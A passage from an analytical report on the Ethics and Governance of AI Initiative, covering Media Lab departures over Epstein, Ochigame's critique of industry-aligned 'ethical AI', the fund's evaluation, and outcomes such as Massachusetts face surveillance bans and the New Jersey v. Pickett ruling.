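Ethan Zuckerman, who ran the Media Lab's Center for Civic Media, had urged Ito in 2013 to break off contact with Epstein. On August 20, 2019, Zuckerman announced that he would leave at the end of the academic year. His group worked on social justice and the inclusion of marginalised people, and he felt it could not credibly do that work from a lab that had disguised its relationship with Epstein. The Tech's 2026 article originally mentioned Zuckerman among people with ties to Epstein, but the paper removed his name after concluding he had not been directly involved.

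J. Nathan Matias, a visiting scholar, announced his departure the next day. His project CivilServant, which the Initiative also funded, ran experiments with online communities on problems such as harassment. Matias said that he could not do research meant to protect women and other vulnerable people from abuse at a place with such a relationship with Epstein. He took the work to Cornell University, where it became the Citizens and Technology Lab.

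The Initiative had also supported Gobo, a tool from Zuckerman's group that gathered users' social media posts and let them adjust the filters. They could ask, for example, for more posts with opposing political views or fewer rude ones. Zuckerman moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2020, and his new group there rebuilt Gobo to work with other social networks. The Media Lab lost these people because of the scandal, but their projects survived.

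### Ochigame's case against "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months, stopped working there on the day of Ito's apology. Ochigame's article in The Intercept, published that December, is about how the technology industry used academic work on ethics, and it says little about Epstein.

Ochigame distinguishes three ways to regulate a technology. A government can leave it alone and let companies write voluntary principles. It can pass moderate rules, such as a requirement to test for bias, that don't cost companies much profit. Or it can restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third, and Ochigame thinks "ethical AI" gave them a respectable way to do so. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned city government from using face recognition. Microsoft meanwhile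 lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias. Ochigame adds that large companies may even prefer mild rules to none, because they can more easily afford the staff to comply.

The main evidence is a dispute over S.B. 10, a California measure to replace cash bail with a system that relied on pretrial risk assessment. The measure directed the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, to address bias in the risk assessment tools. In November 2018, the staff of the Partnership on AI, whose members included the Media Lab, asked academic members to help write a statement to the council.

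Ochigame and three colleagues at the lab objected to the draft, which set out minimum requirements for using pretrial risk assessment tools responsibly. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether. One colleague wrote that the draft treated risk assessment as a technical problem that better data could solve. The Partnership then added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and says it was easy to make because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools.

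This last point also weakens the argument, because companies with nothing to sell had no obvious reason to defend risk scores. The best explanation is that they wanted a precedent that courts should fix biased software instead of banning it, which would be worth a lot to companies that sell face recognition. But this is a guess, and Ochigame has no document that shows it. In any case, S.B. 10 never took effect, because California's voters rejected it in a referendum in November 2020.

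In December 2018 the four researchers asked Ito to take the Media Lab out of the Partnership. One suggested giving the money the lab spent on it to groups doing better work on criminal justice. Ito largely agreed with their criticism. He told David Siegel, a hedge fund manager, that the Partnership was watering down what the lab said about pretrial scores. The next month he met Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and they discussed how AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". The lab still stayed in the Partnership, which Ochigame attributes to Ito asking these executives for money while criticising them. Ito had described Siegel as a "potential funder". Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to Ochigame's requests for comment.

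### How well the charge fits the Initiative

This is convincing as an account of Ito and the Partnership, because much of it rests on what Ito and his colleagues wrote at the time. One participant selected those messages, but Ito's complaint to Siegel is hard to interpret in the Partnership's favor.

The links to the Initiative are weaker. Ochigame points out that its director, Tim Hwang, came from Google, that most of its money came from technology investors, and that it sponsored a conference on fairness and accountability alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft. These ties gave industry access to the Initiative, and that access could have shaped which questions seemed worth funding. Showing that it did would require knowing which projects the Initiative turned down and why.

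The work it funded often went against industry's preferences. It supported researchers who told lawmakers that pretrial risk scores were flawed, much the same position that Ochigame's group took against the Partnership. It also paid for the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against face recognition in Massachusetts. That campaign sought the third kind of regulation, which companies oppose. One of Ochigame's four examples of a ban is in Somerville, in the same state.

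Ochigame had made a related point to Ito, writing that if tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals didn't let the lab take a bold position, it was hard to say what would. The article wrongly says that Knight largely supported the fund; Knight pledged less than a fifth of the money. Still, no technology company was among the donors, which the researchers saw as a source of independence. But companies supplied much of the Media Lab's ordinary budget through membership fees, so the Initiative's grants could free a research project from industry without freeing the lab's director.

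Other projects fit Ochigame's theory better. Amazon's adoption of the Oxford fairness measure was voluntary, but it is a good example of the second kind of regulation because a company can add a bias test to its software and go on selling much the same product. The Oxford researchers had no control over how Amazon used their work.

Etulain and colleagues suggest that the Initiative may be seen as a counterweight to industry's resources, though they admit that donors can't match what companies spend. This description fits the advocacy grants well. But it is flattering, it comes from a report that the Initiative's fiscal sponsor commissioned, and it doesn't address the Media Lab's membership of the Partnership.

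Ochigame's largest claim is that most well-funded work on ethical AI serves the industry's agenda. The article doesn't count the projects or their funding, so readers can't check this. Ochigame also says the field barely existed before 2017, which is too strong. Researchers had been holding workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2014, and ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores was independent of any corporate ethics programme. Ochigame does mention earlier papers, including an influential one from Microsoft in 2012, and concedes that some of the later research is useful.

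The Intercept had its own conflict of interest, which the article discloses. Pierre Omidyar funded the publication, and his firm was the Initiative's other large donor, alongside Hoffman. If anything, this counts slightly in favour of his independence as a donor, because The Intercept attacked a programme that he also funded.

Elettra Bietti's January 2020 paper *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* partly answers this kind of criticism. Bietti was a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School and affiliated with the Berkman Klein Center, so she was not a complete outsider. She agrees that companies use the language of ethics to avoid regulation, but she worries that critics then reduce ethics to company boards and voluntary codes, and dismiss moral philosophy along with them. She argues that philosophy can help people judge those boards and codes, and the laws that might replace them.

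Bietti's defence of philosophy is a good reply to anyone who thinks ethics is useless, but Ochigame doesn't quite say that. The article's demand for enforceable limits on surveillance is itself a moral argument. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues later reprinted the article in *Economies of Virtue*, a collection that also includes an essay by Corinne Cath and Os Keyes on complicity in AI ethics. Bietti's defence also doesn't change the facts of the S.B. 10 episode. Some of Ito's researchers opposed the Partnership's position, and he agreed with much of what they said but kept the lab in the Partnership.

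## How did the fund end, and what did it change?

The Initiative seems to have made its last new grants in 2019, and its last project finished in 2022. The best-supported changes it helped bring about are local limits on face recognition in Massachusetts. It also helped start several organisations that still exist. Most of its other claims of influence rest on what grantees said about themselves.

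### The money runs out

Etulain and colleagues count 9 grants in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019, plus one whose dates they don't know. The only open competition closed to applicants in October 2018. The busiest year was 2019, with 32 projects running. One project ran until 2022. It was probably the Oxford Internet Institute's, because a footnote gives 2022 as that project's end date.

The donors didn't renew the fund, and none of them seems to have said publicly why. Etulain and colleagues say only that it was nearing "the end of its funding" when the Miami Foundation hired them in August 2021. The fund probably ended because it had spent its money. By the evaluators' count, the donors had put in $26 million, and $23.3 million of it went to grants. The rest presumably paid for the director, the administration and the evaluation. The Epstein scandal may have made the donors less keen to continue,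 but there is no direct evidence of this.

In September 2026, the home page of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative still described the work it was supporting "at present".

### How the evaluators worked

The evaluators read more than 200 documents from the Miami Foundation, including proposals, grant agreements and grantees' progress reports. They asked for 37 interviews and completed 30, of which 25 were with grantees, three with the anchors and only two with outside organisations. They sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight answered.

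So nearly everyone they heard from had received the Initiative's money. Grantees' accounts are good evidence that a briefing or a hearing took place, since grantees know what they did and a false claim would be fairly easy to catch. They are much weaker evidence that the briefing changed anything, because a researcher who meets a legislator doesn't see the legislator's other meetings and has an obvious reason to tell a funder that the meeting went well.

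Some of the numbers also cover more than the work the Initiative funded. Michael Morisy of MuckRock, which helps journalists get and analyse public records, told the evaluators that 4,000 newsrooms were on its platform. That figure covers all of MuckRock's products, but the Initiative paid $150,000 for one set of document-sorting tools.

Grantees may have understated their influence on companies, however. Some had signed confidentiality agreements or didn't want to annoy a company they worked with. Meedan, which makes fact-checking software, said some of its partners had changed their policies because of its advice, and that this was underreported.

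The Initiative also never had a theory of change, an explicit account of how its grants were supposed to lead to results. The evaluators wrote one after almost all the money had been given out. Nobody had said in 2017 how much policy change $23 million should produce, so there was no target to judge the results against.

The evaluation's main text never mentions Epstein, although the evaluators interviewed Joi Ito in January 2022 and identify him as the Media Lab's former director. The omission is harder to excuse because they set out to examine how the Initiative was run, including its transparency, as well as the impact of the grants.

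### The evaluation's verdict

Etulain and colleagues found that 14 of the 39 grantees (36%) gave examples of informing government or industry. Ten (26%) linked a specific change in policy or practice to their work. Seven grantees, which received 6% of the money, reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes.

The ten include both anchors. The other eight are the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, AI Now, CivilServant, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, the Oxford Internet Institute, the University of Regina and Harvard's programme on armed conflict. Together, these eight received about $2.8 million, or 12% of the total.

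The count of policy changes does not show that small grants to outsiders were better value than the 62% that went to the anchors, because it misses the research and teaching that made up much of the anchors' work. The count is also generous, since it includes the University of Regina for its experiments with Google and TikTok, which are not changes in policy.

The Initiative did worse at building a community. The anchors had promised "a common roof" for academics, civil society and industry. Etulain and colleagues found no sustained collaboration even between the two anchors, and no official effort to connect the funded projects. Some interviewees thought a community definitely existed and the anchors had helped build it. Others saw a healthy field in which computer scientists and social scientists had never really come together. By 2022, the university courses the anchors created no longer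 seemed to be available.

To address these gaps, the evaluators mainly recommend that future funders choose a more diverse set of grantees, define the community they want to build, and agree at the start on a theory of change and a few measurements. They also recommend paying someone to review the results at least twice a year. If the Initiative had done this, the evaluators would not have had to reconstruct its purpose in 2021. But their data would still have come from the grantees, which is the main weakness in their evidence. Asking the officials and companies that grantees say they influenced would be a better check.

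### Face surveillance in Massachusetts

The ACLU of Massachusetts has the strongest claim of influence. Its $500,000 grant supported the Press Pause on Face Surveillance campaign. The group told the evaluators that the money let it hire a lawyer, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, who gave it the capacity to win seven local bans.

According to ACLU of Massachusetts' *5 Years of Delivering Results* (2023), the campaign began in June 2019, and Somerville passed the state's first ban that month. Brookline and Northampton followed in December, and Cambridge, Springfield, Boston and Easthampton in the first seven months of 2020. Worcester became the eighth in December 2021, a month after the ACLU answered the survey, which explains why the evaluators count eight bans and the ACLU seven. "Eight bans" is a slight overstatement, because Springfield's measure was a moratorium.

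There is also evidence that the lawyer did the work. In *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston*, Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020) urged the city council to pass the ban, and the council did so later that month. Kade Crockford directs the ACLU branch's technology programme. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Cambridge councillor who had proposed the ban there thanked the ACLU for its support.

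State legislators also credited the ACLU, and Crockford in particular, with the compromise that became state law, according to Biometric Update's *State facial recognition regulations considered*, which summarizes The New York Times' *How One State Managed to Actually Write Rules on Facial Recognition* (2021). The Times article reports that the ACLU had sent more than 400 public records requests to state and federal agencies and found that police regularly used face recognition.

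Still, the grant doesn't account for all of this. The ACLU of Massachusetts points out that the national ACLU and other civil rights groups had been campaigning for local control of police surveillance since 2016. Somerville acted in the month Press Pause began, so work on its ban must have started earlier. *Boston City Council Hearing on Proposed Ordinance to Ban Face Surveillance* (Falcon-Morano, 2020) lists ten other organisations that supported Boston's ban, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the Boston Teachers Union. Some of these cities would probably have acted without the grant, but a full-time lawyer plausibly made the bans come faster and spread further.

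The ACLU of Massachusetts counts almost 1.5 million people in the eight municipalities, about a fifth of the state's population. Massachusetts has never had a statewide ban, although the evaluation's summary refers to "the ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts". Each local measure binds only that municipality's own agencies, and state law allows the police to use face recognition under certain conditions.

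Those conditions are in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220*, which came from a police reform law of December 2020. Police must send a written request to the motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. They also need a court order, except in an emergency or to identify a dead person. A judge can approve a search that is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. Police may also accept a match from someone else's system if no public agency knowingly broke these rules by asking for it or helping to get it.

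The reform law also created a commission to study the technology, and Crockford was a member. In March 2022 the commission recommended tighter rules, which lawmakers have been trying to pass since January 2023. The current attempt is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.1053* (2025). The judiciary committee backed it in September 2025, but on November 24, 2026, it was still in the Senate Ways and Means Committee. The House version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.4640* (2025), was still in the equivalent House committee in August. Both bills will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass them before its session ends in January 2027.

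### DNA software in New Jersey

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received $235,000, partly to write briefs in court cases about secret software, including *New Jersey v. Pickett*. Etulain and colleagues say the court in that case ruled "in favor of reversing the use of AI to imprison", which is a poor description of the decision.

Prosecutors in Corey Pickett's murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. His lawyers wanted to inspect its source code, which its maker said was a trade secret. In February 2021 a state appeals court ordered access for the defence's experts, under conditions to protect the secret, so they could test the program's reliability. The court didn't exclude the DNA evidence or free anyone.

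This is a narrower victory than the evaluation implies, but it has lasted. A federal court in Pennsylvania cited *Pickett* in *US v. Ellis*, another dispute over DNA software, and agreed with arguments the EFF made. In 2023 the New Jersey appeals court relied on *Pickett* again when it ordered prosecutors in *State v. Arteaga* to give the defendant information about the face recognition system that had identified him.

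The EFF's contribution is harder to judge. The evaluators relied on the EFF's own final report. Several other groups also filed briefs in *Pickett*, and the defendant's lawyers would have asked for the code anyway. The Pennsylvania case is better evidence of the EFF's influence, if the judge adopted the EFF's reasoning as its report claims.

### Canada's impact assessments

In April 2018 AI Now proposed that public agencies carry out an "algorithmic impact assessment" before using an automated system. An agency would tell the public about the system and let outside researchers examine its effects. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect a year later, requires federal departments to complete an assessment with the same name.

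The shared name and the timing make some influence likely. But according to Etulain and colleagues, AI Now told the fund only that the Canadian government had proposed such a requirement while drafting the rules, not that officials had got the idea from its report. Canadian officials had been working on guidance for government AI since 2017, so AI Now can't have started the process, though it may well have supplied the idea for this requirement.

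Canada's version is also milder. A department answers a questionnaire about its own system, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. The department must publish the result, and the higher levels require some form of outside review. This gives independent researchers less access than AI Now wanted. The directive is still in force, with several amendments, but it covers only the federal government. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI in private companies died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

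### Pinterest and Twitter

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, spent its $250,000 on two fellows who studied disinformation. It told the fund that the fellows had contributed to Pinterest's removal of anti-vaccination links, to bans on political advertising at Pinterest and Twitter, and to better advertising rules at Google, Snap and Twitch. Mozilla acknowledged that it was difficult to attribute these changes directly to the fellows' work.

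The fellows did reach people with influence. Camille François testified about disinformation to a House of Representatives committee and answered questions from the chair of the Federal Election Commission. Mozilla also said that some unnamed platforms had contacted it about how to avoid spreading false health information.

But the companies had other reasons to act. Twitter announced its ban in October 2019, while Facebook was being heavily criticized for letting politicians run false ads. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that political reach should be earned, not bought. Pinterest had blocked searches about vaccines in late 2018, when concern about vaccine misinformation was widespread. Amazon publicly credited the Oxford researchers for their fairness measure, but neither Twitter nor Pinterest seems to have publicly credited Mozilla.

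The change at Twitter didn't last either. The company, now called X, began to relax its ban on political ads in January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, and allowed American political campaigns to advertise again that August. Legal reforms are much harder to undo than a company's own policy. The evaluators didn't expect the Initiative's reforms to be reversed soon, and so far they have mostly been right.

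### What outlived the money

Some of the smaller grants had lasting effects because they turned a project into an organisation. Cornell University received $166,714 for FAT ML, which had been a small workshop attached to larger machine-learning conferences. The workshop became a separate conference, now called FAccT, which the Association for Computing Machinery runs. FAccT met in Athens in 2025. One organiser told Etulain and colleagues that it had helped make AI ethics a legitimate subject in technical fields.

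The field was growing quickly with or without the Initiative, though. The organisers had planned to keep an annotated bibliography of the field's research, but gave up within the first year of the grant because there was too much to include.

The Markup had raised $25 million by the time its $750,000 grant from the Initiative ended in April 2019. Most of that money was a $20 million gift from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, so the Initiative was an early but small funder. That month, The Markup's management fired Julia Angwin, the editor-in-chief, and most of the journalists resigned in protest. Angwin returned in August, and The Markup began publishing in February 2020. In 2024, it merged into CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California.

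DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, moved from the think tank New America to Stanford University and received several years of funding from the Ford Foundation. CivilServant continued at Cornell. The Data Nutrition Project was still running in 2022, with a part-time team.

Tattle, the Indian fact-checking group, may be the clearest case of a grant creating something. It had been an open-source project, and the $100,000 grant allowed its founders to leave their jobs and work on it full time. Tattle has since worked on a WhatsApp tip line, launched in 2024, where people in India can send suspected deepfakes.

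The programmes inside Harvard have been less durable. Assembly, the anchors' joint programme for technology professionals, became part of the Berkman Klein Center's Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which was set up to last only three years. The Shorenstein Center's project on media manipulation began to shut down in 2023. Its director, Joan Donovan, left for Boston University and accused Harvard of closing the project to please Meta, Facebook's parent company. Harvard denied this and said the project needed a faculty member to lead it.

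### The donors' later AI funds

Some of the same donors have since joined much larger efforts. In November 2023, Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation were among the foundations that promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. Omidyar Network then helped found Humanity AI, which ten foundations announced in October 2025 with $500 million over five years. The ten included Mozilla's foundation, once a grantee of the Initiative, but not Knight, Hewlett or Reid Hoffman. Humanity AI has no university anchors. Its members make their own grants in areas such as education, democracy and work, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund. This makes it less likely that two institutions will receive most of the money, although small groups unknown to the foundations could still struggle to get funding.
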